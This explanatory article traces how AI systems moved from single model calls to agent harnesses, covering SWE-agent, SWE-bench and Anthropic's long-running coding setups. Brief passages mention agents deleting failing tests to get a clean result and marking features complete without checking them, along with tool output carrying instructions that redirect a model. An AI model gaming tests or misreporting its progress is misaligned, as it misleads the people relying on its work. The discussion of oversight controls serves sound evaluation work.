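# The shift from single AI responses to persistent agents, and what it means for judging capability

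## How a model call differs from an agent run

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Most people first met such models as chatbots, which answer one message at a time, and researchers tested them similarly, with a fixed list of questions and an answer key. Developers now also build models into software that can run commands, open web pages, edit files or spend money, and that passes the results back to the model so the work can continue. A model together with such software is an agent. One instruction to an agent can set off hundreds of actions over hours or days, and some agents carry notes, unfinished tasks and login details from one job to the next.

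A chatbot's answer comes from one pass through a model, while a repaired program or a completed purchase comes from many passes, plus everything the surrounding software did in between. This difference changes what there is to test. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how evaluators moved from marking final answers to checking whether a task reached its intended end state.

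### A single call

In a model call, a program sends a model some text, called the context, and gets text back. Developers measure both in tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. *Using the Messages API*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a minimal example in which the request contains "Hello, Claude" (12 tokens in) and the reply is "Hello!" (6 tokens out). The API also returns a code for why the model stopped. Here the model had finished its reply, but it could also have reached a limit on output length or declined the request.

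After the reply, the model keeps nothing of the exchange. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because other software stores the transcript and resends it. In the guide's second example, the developer's program has to send the greeting, the reply and the new question together, a total of 30 input tokens, and the model processes all of it from scratch. The developer can even write the earlier replies by hand, because the service accepts "Claude" messages that Claude never produced.

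Vendors can store the earlier text, but the model still retains nothing between calls. OpenAI, whose documentation calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", lets developers point to an earlier response by an identifier instead of resending the text. It still bills the customer for all the earlier tokens in the chain as input. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, describe a model as both stateless and stochastic, meaning that it samples its answer afresh each time, so two calls with the same context can return different text.

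Every model also has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined in one call. Anything that does not fit in the window, or is not included in it, does not affect the output.

### The loop

A model that only produces text needs other software to open a file or run a test. Engineers call this software the harness (many papers say "scaffold"). The harness builds the context for each call, carries out the actions the model requests, keeps records and ends the run. The functions it offers the model, such as a file search, a command line or a payment form, are called tools.

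Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carries out a task. The harness first assembles a context: general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. It sends this to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the request and the tool's output to the end of the context, and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request. A run is one such stretch of work, from receiving a task to stopping.

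Every call in an agent run resends what came before, so long runs can require a lot of repeated computation that single answers do not. If each step adds the same amount of text, the hundredth call carries a hundred portions, and the hundred calls together carry 5,050. Bolin acknowledges that the volume of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Codex limits the computation by keeping the old context unchanged at the start of the new one, so the server can reuse earlier work.

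Even with caching, a long run will eventually fill the context window. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both handle this by compaction, which replaces the older part of the transcript with something shorter. Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. By step 200, the model may be working from a summary of what the user wrote instead of the exact words it had at step 10.

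Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, put the loop into a notation that keeps its parts separate. They write an agent as $H[M]$, a harness $H$ applied to a model $M$. At step $t$ the environment, meaning whatever the agent observes and changes, is in some state $e_t$. For a coding agent that state would be the contents of the repository, the folder of files that make up the program. The environment gives off a raw signal $x_t$, and then three things happen:

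$$o_t = \text{Observe}(x_t, \mu_t), \qquad c_t = \text{Context}(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t), \qquad y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t).$$

The harness turns the signal into an observation $o_t$. It then builds the context $c_t$ from the goal $g$, the observations so far and its own memory $\mu_t$, which holds summaries, saved notes and bookkeeping. The model produces a proposal $y_t$, and the sign $\sim$ marks this as a random draw. If the harness carries out an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state,

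$$e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t),$$

where $T$ stands for however the environment responds, and the harness updates its memory from $\mu_t$ to $\mu_{t+1}$.

The notation distinguishes a proposal $y_t$, which is text, from an action $a_t$, which is an event in the environment. One model call can lead to several actions or none. The notation also distinguishes the environment from the harness memory $\mu_t$, which is a record of the environment and can be wrong. For example, if a colleague edits a file after the agent has read it, the transcript still holds the old version. Claude Code handles this case by adding a note to the context when such a file changes on disk.

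### What the harness does, on one small task

Zhang and colleagues divide the harness into six interfaces. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly the same six under slightly different names.

| Interface | What the harness does there |
|---|---|
| Observe | Turns raw feedback, such as terminal output or a screenshot, into a form the model can use |
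| Context | Selects and arranges the instructions, history, tool descriptions and notes for the next call |
| Control | Starts each call, retries after faults, delegates, requests input from a person, ends the run |
| Act | Turns a proposal into a real operation |
| Update | Saves memory and files for later steps |
| Govern | Enforces permissions and budgets, checks results, hands over the finished work |

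Anthropic's documentation describes a short run that shows all of them. The user's request is "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains program code, and the tests are small programs that check whether that code behaves correctly.

The harness puts this request into a context with its standing instructions and tool descriptions (Context). The model replies with a tool request to run the project's tests. The harness checks the tool request against its permission rules (Govern). The developer may have approved all test commands in advance, or may want to confirm each one. The harness then runs the command (Act) and captures the terminal output as text (Observe). The output shows three failures. The harness adds the tool request and the output to the transcript (Update). Because the model's reply contained a tool request, the harness calls the model again (Control).

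On the second pass, the model requests two files, auth.ts and the test file. The harness can read both at once because reading changes nothing, but it runs edits and commands one at a time to avoid conflicts. On the third pass, the model requests a change to auth.ts and reruns the tests, and all three tests now pass. The fourth reply is plain text reporting the fix, so the harness ends the run and returns the message with the token count and cost. Anthropic's example figure for this kind of job is about three cents.

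Small changes to the harness would have changed the outcome, even with the same model. If a rule had forbidden edits, the model would have received a rejection message instead of a result, and auth.ts would still be broken. If the developer had capped the run at two passes, it would have ended before the edit. With a cap of three, the file would have been fixed and the tests would have passed, but the run would have ended with an error because no pass remained for the closing message.

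Conversely, an agent could delete the failing tests, get a clean result and end its run normally with the bug still there. Zhang and colleagues therefore score task performance (how well the final state meets the goal) separately from operational validity (whether the run ended normally and left something an evaluator can assess).

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes four necessary conditions for a harness. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, the model cannot perceive or change anything outside its context. Without context management, useful information gets lost among old output. The fourth condition is at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions, such as a hard limit or an automatic check, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported. An instruction in the prompt to be honest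 about failures would not qualify. De Macedo also distinguishes the agent harness, which operates while the agent works, from the evaluation harness, an older term for software that gives a model a set of test tasks and scores the results afterwards.

Such controls may not cover every tool an agent uses. The Codex sandbox, which restricts what a command can access, covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Bolin notes that tools a user connects from elsewhere have to supply their own safeguards. Knowing that an agent ran "in a sandbox" is therefore not enough to determine what it could do.

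### What lasts after the run

A session is the transcript of messages and tool calls in which a run takes place. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a new session in Claude Code starts with a fresh context. Other things carry over between sessions, and people tend to call them all "memory" or "persistence". In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish six kinds of persistence.

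Interaction persistence keeps a conversation going from one message to the next. Task persistence allows work to pause and resume, so a developer can reopen the auth.ts session the next day with the earlier file contents and test output restored. Episodic memory stores observations from past encounters. Claude Code, for example, saves notes as it works and loads up to the first 200 lines of them at the start of each session. Skill persistence preserves a procedure that worked, as in Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft that built a library of its own small programs. Environmental persistence means the world stays changed, or keeps changing, when the agent is not observing it. The corrected auth.ts remains on disk even if someone deletes every record of the correction. Authority persistence means a credential or a permission to act lasts beyond the occasion a person granted it for.

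A system can have some of these and lack others. In one run, Devarajan and colleagues asked Claude Code, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, to add performance tracing to a genomics program. The agent succeeded after 50 tool calls and 2.84 million input tokens. Along the way, it discovered that the tracing software needed an extra build option and would not build with the default compiler. The working program remained, but these discoveries were recorded only in the transcript and were lost with it, so a second run would have to repeat the work of finding them.

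Zhu and Cai regard lasting authority as a different kind of risk from lasting memory. An agent that can act repeatedly on a live system may do so after the policy behind its permission has changed, or when its actions affect people nobody originally considered. They want such permissions to have renewal conditions, a budget and a way to revoke them. This matters most for assistants that stay on between requests, because they may act when no one has just asked them to.

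### Errors over a long run

Guo and colleagues point out that small errors can compound when an agent calls a model over and over, and that traditional tests, which fix the input and score the output once, are a poor guide to this. Some arithmetic shows the size of the effect. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance that the whole run succeeds is

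$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Now suppose that the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten. The chance of an uncorrected error at any step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the run succeeds with probability

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

Repair does not improve the agent's first attempt at each step, but it raises the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of finishing from about 69 steps to about 693. A harness can supply part of that repair by running the tests after every edit and showing the model the failures, so an agent can finish many more tasks without a large improvement in the model.

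The calculation depends heavily on errors at different steps being independent. Zhu and Cai use the same formula, $p^k$, for the chance that an agent succeeds on $k$ runs in a row, and they caution that correlated failures or a changing environment can make reliability worse. Within a single run, if the model misreads a file at step 10, the misreading stays in the context, and the steps that rely on it no longer have a 1% error rate.

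Correlation between errors can also raise the success rate. If 99 runs in 100 are flawless and the other goes wrong at every step, the average error rate per step is still 1%, but 99% of runs succeed. If errors were independent, about 37% of 100-step runs would succeed. Predicting the success rate therefore requires knowing how errors cluster as well as the accuracy per step.

The assumption about repair is just as fragile. A checker that reads the same misleading context as the agent is likely to miss the same mistake, and tests the agent wrote can reflect its own misunderstanding, as Zhu and Cai observe. Some errors also cannot be undone. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit, but the snapshots do not cover databases or other remote systems. Each repair also uses steps and money that the run may not have. However, many steps in a real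 run are searches and readings, where a mistake wastes only a little time. The figures of 37% and 90% illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for an actual agent.

### What a result measures

Devarajan and colleagues then built a harness extension, Phronix, that stores working procedures from earlier runs and loads them into later ones. With it, and without retraining, two of the cheaper models they tested went from solving 29% and 27% of their tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, to solving 91% and 87%. Phronix also retries failing tasks, so the gain comes from both the stored procedures and the extra attempts. It would be strange to credit either to the model, but the model still contributed, since it had to write the code.

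Researchers define the thing being tested differently. Zhang and colleagues treat the pairing of a model and a harness, $H[M]$, as the agent, and keep the environment and the criteria for success outside it. They ran several models in several harnesses to study how the two interact. Zhu and Cai attribute any reported result to a configured system, $S = (M, H, E, U)$, which also includes the environment $E$ and the user or institution $U$ that sets the goal and grants the authority to pursue it. Benchmark tables often use the narrowest definition and list a score next to a model's name.

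When an agent succeeds or fails at a long task, the result may measure the model alone, the model and its harness together, or one specific configuration, and this affects what anyone can conclude from the score. A score that measures the model alone should carry over when a company uses that model in a different harness. A score that measures the model and harness together should carry over to new tasks of the same kind, but perhaps not to a different harness. If the score also depends on the stored notes, permissions, budget and state of the environment that day, it describes only that configuration, and any wider claim needs further evidence.

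## SWE-agent and the first tool-using models, 2021 to 2024

In 2024, researchers at Princeton University tested GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 programming problems under several conditions. It solved fewer than 3% of them when it had to answer in a single response and 18% when it worked through SWE-agent, software they had designed for it. SWE-agent combined ideas that other groups had worked out one at a time since 2021.

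### Browsing, reasoning and calling tools

In 2021, language models usually answered factual questions from what they had learned in training. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web before answering. At each step, the harness gave the model a text summary that included the question and the visible part of the current web page. The model replied with one command from a short list, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Each step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only memory of earlier steps. When the browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved quotations and wrote an answer.

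GPT-3 did not know the browser's command format, so the researchers collected about 6,000 examples of people using the browser and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They also trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one this second model scored highest. Human judges preferred these selected answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, so the result already depended on the number of attempts as well as on the model that wrote the answers. WebGPT could gather information over many steps, which a single response cannot do, but it could only read, and it needed human demonstrations for the one environment it worked in.

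Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, got similar behaviour without retraining or demonstrations on that scale. They put one to six worked examples in the context of PaLM-540B, a large Google model. The examples interleaved actions and their results with "thoughts", short texts that plan the next step or record what a search found. A thought changes nothing in the environment, but it stays in the context and so affects later calls. On Fever, a fact-checking dataset, the model judged 60.9% of claims correctly with thoughts and Wikipedia searches, 58.9% with searches alone and 56.3% with reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, reasoning alone did slightly better than ReAct (29.4% against 27.4%). The gains were larger in interactive tasks. In a text-based game, ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning (trial and reward)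 by 34 percentage points.

The source of that gain is in some doubt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance in the same game to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, not to the interleaved thoughts. ReAct also had a characteristic failure in which the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues counted this among the reasoning errors, which made up 47% of the HotpotQA failures they inspected.

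Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, moved tool use into training. Their model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and software ran the calls. The researchers kept a call only if

$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau.$$

Here $L^+$ is the model's error in predicting the next words when it has the call and its result. $L^-$ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, and $\tau$ is a threshold. A lookup of the Nile's length, placed just before the text gives that length, scores 2.08. A pointless division of 85 patients by the 23 in "23%" scores −0.02. The researchers then trained the model further on the text with the useful calls left in.

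Toolformer scored 27.3% on questions about dates, compared with 3.9% for the original model and 0.8% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. It had therefore learned when a tool call was worth making, using a handful of examples per tool. But it could not use tools in a loop, so it could not pass one tool's output to another or refine a search. Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per input, partly to stop it from calling tools endlessly.

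### AutoGPT and function calling

Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT in March 2023. A user typed in a goal, and the program prompted GPT-4 to split it into tasks and carry them out using web searches and files. Nobody had to specify the steps in advance or approve each result before the next step began.

In practice, AutoGPT often stalled. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) describes how it could get stuck in a loop without detecting it, especially on complex or ambiguous problems. According to *DANA* (2024), developers found it useful for open-ended work such as internet research, but slow, expensive and disappointing at coding. Repetition was common enough in early agents that *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which covers tests of GPT-4 agents, lists it as one of four grounds for ending a run.

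The usual remedies for looping agents are in the harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a hard limit on steps, a check for the same tool call recurring within a short window, and a check for whether anything has changed in the last few steps. The repetition check can wrongly flag coding work, because an agent that edits a file and reruns the same test repeats a call while making progress. Some developers still leave out the limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports that a scan of 6,549 agent projects found 68 confirmed infinite-loop faults in 47 of them, including a retry loop with no cap on attempts, time or tool calls.

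Early harnesses also had to pick commands out of free text, and a slightly misworded command could fail. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with extra training for calling functions. A developer describes the available functions, and the model can return a structured request that names one and fills in its arguments. Asked "What's the weather like in Boston?", the model could request a weather function with Boston as the location. In *OpenAI*, a blog post about the release, Willison called function calling effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern.

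Function calling made tool requests more reliable, but developers still had to write the rest of the loop, including memory and the stopping rule. OpenAI warned that text returned by a tool could contain instructions that lead the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to ask the user for confirmation before an agent sent an email or bought something.

### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

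Most coding benchmarks of the time tested whether a model could write a few lines of self-contained code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a harder benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report problems with it. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept only accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and modified the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without each fix and dropped every case where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 problems.

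For each problem, the system under test receives the issue report, which averages 195 words, and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. The system has to produce a patch, which is a list of changes to specific lines. The graders apply the patch and run tests that the system never sees. Some tests should go from failing to passing, and others (a median of 51 per problem) check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The problem counts as resolved only if all of these tests pass. The human fixes changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the work is finding which lines to change.

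In the first tests, the best model, Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the problems. Whole projects did not fit in a context window, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to select files that shared words with the issue report, and the model wrote its patch in a single response. When the researchers raised the limit on retrieved text from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the search found an average of 51% of the relevant files, up from 30%, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%. When they showed it only the lines that the human fix had changed, with 15 lines on either side, it resolved 5.93%. This condition reveals the location of the bug, so it is not a fair test of the whole job, but it shows that the choice of context could triple a score without an agent loop.

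### An interface designed for a model

Several of the same researchers then built an agent that could find the relevant code itself. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found that models made poor use of the obvious tool, the Linux shell, where programmers type commands and read the output as text. A broad search could fill the context with irrelevant lines, and a command that changed a file often printed nothing, so the model had no confirmation of what it had done. Human programmers don't work only in a shell but also use specialised editors, and Yang and colleagues argued that models likewise need an interface suited to them, which they called an agent-computer interface.

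SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, with a count of the lines above and below. The edit command replaces a range of lines in one step and displays the new version. Before accepting an edit, the harness runs a linter, a program that detects errors such as a missing bracket. If it finds a serious error, the harness discards the edit and shows the model the error, with a prompt to try again. The search commands return at most 50 matches. If there are more, the model gets only a suggestion to search for something more specific.

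The harness also shortened the history by keeping the five most recent outputs in full and reducing each older one to a single line, which saved space and removed outdated views of files. The agent could still use ordinary shell commands. Each problem had a budget of $4. When that ran out, the harness submitted whatever edits the agent had made.

### The same model with and without the interface

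The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's results on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems that are more self-contained than the rest.

| Condition | Resolved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single response, files chosen by search | 2.67% (8 problems) | $0.13 |
| Plain shell, no worked demonstration | 7.33% (22) | $0.79 |
| Plain shell, with a demonstration | 11.00% (33) | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent interface, with a demonstration | 18.00% (54) | $1.67 |

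Yang and colleagues report that SWE-agent beat the plain shell by 10.7 percentage points, but this compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to a shell without one. The gap is 7 points when both have a demonstration and about 9 when neither does. They also tuned their interface on separate development problems, whereas they adapted the shell baseline from an earlier project. The experiment therefore shows that a well-designed interface beats an ordinary shell, but not how well a carefully tuned shell agent would have done.

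A shell lets a model explore, and it also spares the model from writing a patch, because the agent edits the files directly and the harness generates the patch. Jimenez and colleagues report that only about 30% of GPT-4 Turbo's single-response patches on these 300 problems could be applied to the code. If the other 70% had applied and succeeded at the same rate, the single-response score would have been about 9%, not far below the shell's 11%. This estimate is probably too high, since the patches that applied may have come from easier problems. Still, some of the early failures happened because the model didn't write a valid patch, and they are weak evidence of whether it could fix the bug.

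The interface also changed which model scored higher. On the full benchmark, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo in the single-response condition, by 3.79% to 1.31%. Inside SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo led by 12.47% to 10.46%. Yang and colleagues had developed the interface with GPT-4 Turbo, which may explain the reversal, although Claude also improved, nearly tripling its score. The single-response scores would have misled someone choosing between the two models for agent work.

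### What the ablations showed

Yang and colleagues ran ablations to see which parts of the interface mattered, removing or altering one part at a time and repeating the test.

| Version of the interface | Resolved | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% | |
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
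| No special search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Full history of outputs | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |

The edit command made the largest difference. Without it, the agent had to rewrite entire files or use shell utilities that are awkward for multi-line changes.

The agent did worse when search showed matches one at a time, as many text editors made for people do, than when it had no search commands at all. A person stops after a few unhelpful matches, but the agent tended to go through every one, which used up its budget or its context window. It also did worse when the file viewer showed 30 lines or the whole file than when it showed 100 lines.

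The smaller drops, of two or three points, could easily be due to chance, because a score of 18% on 300 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The losses from removing the edit command and from showing results one at a time are less likely to be chance.

The transcripts also show why the linter might help. In 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark, the linter rejected at least one edit. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance dropped to 57.2%. Errors in these runs therefore clustered, whereas the earlier 100-step calculation assumed they were independent.

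A larger budget looked unlikely to help much. Successful runs finished with a median of 12 steps and a cost of $1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52. Of the problems SWE-agent solved, 93% were finished before it reached the budget limit. About half of the failures on the 300 problems ended in a fix that was wrong or too narrow, which suggests that the model's programming ability was still a major limit on the agent.

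### Training on actions, MCP and commercial agents

GPT-4 Turbo learned SWE-agent's commands from the instructions in its context. Developers have since trained models on whole agent runs. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a change in the basic unit of training data, from an instruction paired with a response to a sequence of states, actions and observations. In reinforcement learning on such sequences, the model attempts a task many times inside a harness. A grader scores the outcome of each attempt, for example by running tests, and training makes the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely.

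WebGPT was an early use of reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. Nakano and colleagues rewarded the model at the end of each browsing episode, and people preferred its answers to those of the imitation-trained model 58% of the time. Selecting the best of 64 answers worked better then, raising that figure to 68%. By 2025, reinforcement learning on long tasks had become central to commercial agents, and OpenAI used it on real coding tasks to train codex-1, the model behind its Codex cloud agent.

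Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model may have been trained with particular tool conventions, so a harness can suit it well or badly. This makes SWE-agent's experiment harder to repeat cleanly. If a model does worse today after an experimenter replaces the edit command, the new command may be worse designed or only less familiar to the model.

Connecting tools also became easier. With function calling, developers still had to write separate code to link each application to each outside service. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these links. A service describes its functions in a common format, and any harness that supports MCP can offer them to its model. Connecting 10 applications to the same 20 services then takes 30 implementations of the protocol instead of 200 separate links. *From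 Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that software itself should be redesigned for machines to use directly, and so treats interfaces like SWE-agent's as a transitional fix.

Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex agents that spring. Both use the same basic cycle as SWE-agent. Anthropic later built a harness for projects too long to fit in a single context window.

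### SWE-bench in 2026

SWE-agent's scores are now only of historical interest. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems that software developers had checked, and most companies came to report their scores on this version. The best score on it had reached 80.9% by February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped using it.

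OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a specific name that the issue report never mentioned, so a correct fix could fail. A system that failed all the flawed problems could score at most 83.6%, which leaves little room for real improvement above 80.9%. Tests can also be too lenient. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study in which 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

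The other problem was contamination, meaning that the benchmark had appeared in models' training data. Given a short hint about one problem, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact human fix. OpenAI also found signs of contamination in models from Anthropic and Google. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found some contamination, but less.

The harness still affects the scores. Epoch AI, which now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed", reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits. The rise from SWE-agent's 12.47% to 80.9% reflects better models and harnesses, but also a different set of problems and some prior exposure to the answers. The two scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

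Some newer benchmarks list the harness alongside the model, and 2026 experiments that vary the two separately show that both have large effects. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests model-harness pairs on private company code, which models are less likely to have seen. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code led with 38.8%. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so a different selection could easily change the ranking.

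## Anthropic's coding harness for work longer than one context window

Suppose a coding agent adds 2,000 tokens to its context at each step, counting the tool request and its output. After 100 steps, it has filled a window of 200,000 tokens, a common size in 2025. Each call resends the earlier text, so by then the model has processed a total of about 10 million tokens.

Caching reduces the cost, because a cached token costs 10% as much as a fresh one, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). If all the repeated text comes from the cache, those 10 million tokens cost about as much as 1.2 million fresh ones. But cached text takes up as much of the context window as any other text, so the agent still runs out of room at step 100. A million-token window moves the limit to step 500, by which point the model has read about 250 million tokens. Some agents run for much longer. Anthropic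 has let Claude play a Pokémon game for 14,000 steps.

Quality can also drop before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information from its context less accurately as the context grows. The decline is gradual and is steeper in some models than others, but Anthropic reports it in all of them.

### Compaction and what it loses

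When Claude Code compacts a session, the harness has the model summarise the message history. The agent then continues from the summary and the five files it used most recently. The summary should keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and leave out redundant tool output. A milder method deletes only old tool outputs, much as SWE-agent cut each older output to a single line.

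The model has to choose what to keep before it knows what later steps will need. *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, the write-up of a talk by Martin (2026), gives an example. An agent changes a parser and runs the tests, and one fails because the code returns nothing where it should return an empty list. The summary accurately records that the agent attempted the changes and ran the tests, but it omits the failure, so the model doesn't see it on the next call. The agent could find the failure again by rerunning the tests, but that wouldn't recover a user instruction the summary had dropped.

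Long projects need compaction more than once, and each new summary draws on the previous one. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has a 59% chance of surviving five.

Models differ a great deal in how well they handle compaction. Anthropic tested three with the same compaction setup on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Some of the gap may come from the Opus models being better at searching rather than from better summaries, but Sonnet's flat score suggests that it gained nothing from being able to work longer.

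### The November 2025 harness

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The example task was to build a clone of claude.ai, the company's chat website. Even Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, did not build a production-quality application when given only a one-line request.

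Often the agent attempted the whole application at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, the agent found half-written, undocumented code and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the application to run again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session could look at the existing features and conclude too early that the job was done. Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked from end to end.

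Anthropic's solution starts with a session that has its own special prompt, which it calls the initializer agent. This session leaves four things for its successors:

- a script, init.sh, that sets up and starts the application;
- a list of features, each with a field recording whether it works;
- a progress file in which every session logs what it did;
- a first commit in git, a version control program. A commit saves the state of the files with a description, so a later session can see what changed or go back.

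For the claude.ai clone, the list had over 200 features, and the initializer marked them all as failing. One entry, "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", gives five steps for checking the feature, such as clicking the button and confirming that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. The list is in JSON, a structured data format, because the team found that its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text notes.

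Every later session is a coding agent with a fresh context. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic engineers, describe its routine:

1. Find the working directory and read the progress file.
2. Run the setup script and a quick test, to confirm that the application still works.
3. Choose exactly one feature that does not yet pass.
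4. Write the code, then try the feature in a real browser through Puppeteer, a program that clicks and types as a user would.
5. If the feature works, commit the code and mark the feature as passing.
6. If any features remain, end the session and let the harness start another.

A session limited to one feature is less likely to run out of context partway through. The list of failing features makes it harder to mistake a half-built application for a finished one, and the browser test can expose a button that looks right but does nothing. Anthropic also requires each session to leave a "clean state", meaning orderly, documented code with no major bugs, so that the next session can start on a new feature immediately.

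All the continuity is in the files, and a person or a different model could pick up the project from them just as well.

The files can also preserve mistakes. The same agent writes a feature and marks it as passing, and if it does so wrongly, later sessions have no reason to look at that feature again. In an example Martin gives from the Pokémon experiments, Claude saved an incorrect note about its location and fell through the same trapdoor in all five runs that used the note. A separate process corrected the error by comparing the notes with earlier transcripts, and Claude then avoided the trapdoor. Martin calls this result anecdotal.

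Anthropic described the design as only "one possible set of solutions". VentureBeat reported that the company had tried it mainly on web applications and did not know whether one general agent or several specialised ones would work better. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the long feature list could also commit every later session to a design mistake made in the first.

### A compiler from 2,000 sessions

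*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a much larger project. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. It had to be written from scratch and be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

The harness was a few lines of script that started a Claude Code session with a fixed prompt and started another whenever the session ended. Developers call this a Ralph loop, after a technique that Geoffrey Huntley introduced in 2025. The loop had no exit condition, but one agent accidentally ended it with a command that killed every running copy of the shell, including the one running the loop.

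Sixteen such agents ran in parallel, each in its own container (an isolated software environment) with its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent put a small text file naming the task in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git blocked the second claim, and the agent that made it had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. No agent coordinated the others, and the agents had no other way to message each other. They kept notes on progress and failed approaches in the repository, as in the November design.

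Over two weeks, Opus 4.6 worked through nearly 2,000 sessions, read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The total cost was just under $20,000. An average session cost about $10 and used about a million input tokens. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, so the agents wrote about 1,400 tokens per line. Most of those tokens must have been tool requests, reasoning, notes, and code that the agents later replaced.

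Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites and added new checks when he saw agents making new kinds of mistakes. To keep the model's context clear, the tests printed only a few lines and sent the rest to a log file. Left alone, Claude would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast mode that ran a sample of 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could notice when it had broken something, and different agents covered different tests.

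Parallel work went well as long as there were many separate failing tests. Compiling the Linux kernel was one huge task, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got around this with a new test that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files Claude's compiler had compiled, and further tests could narrow it down. This let different agents work on different bugs.

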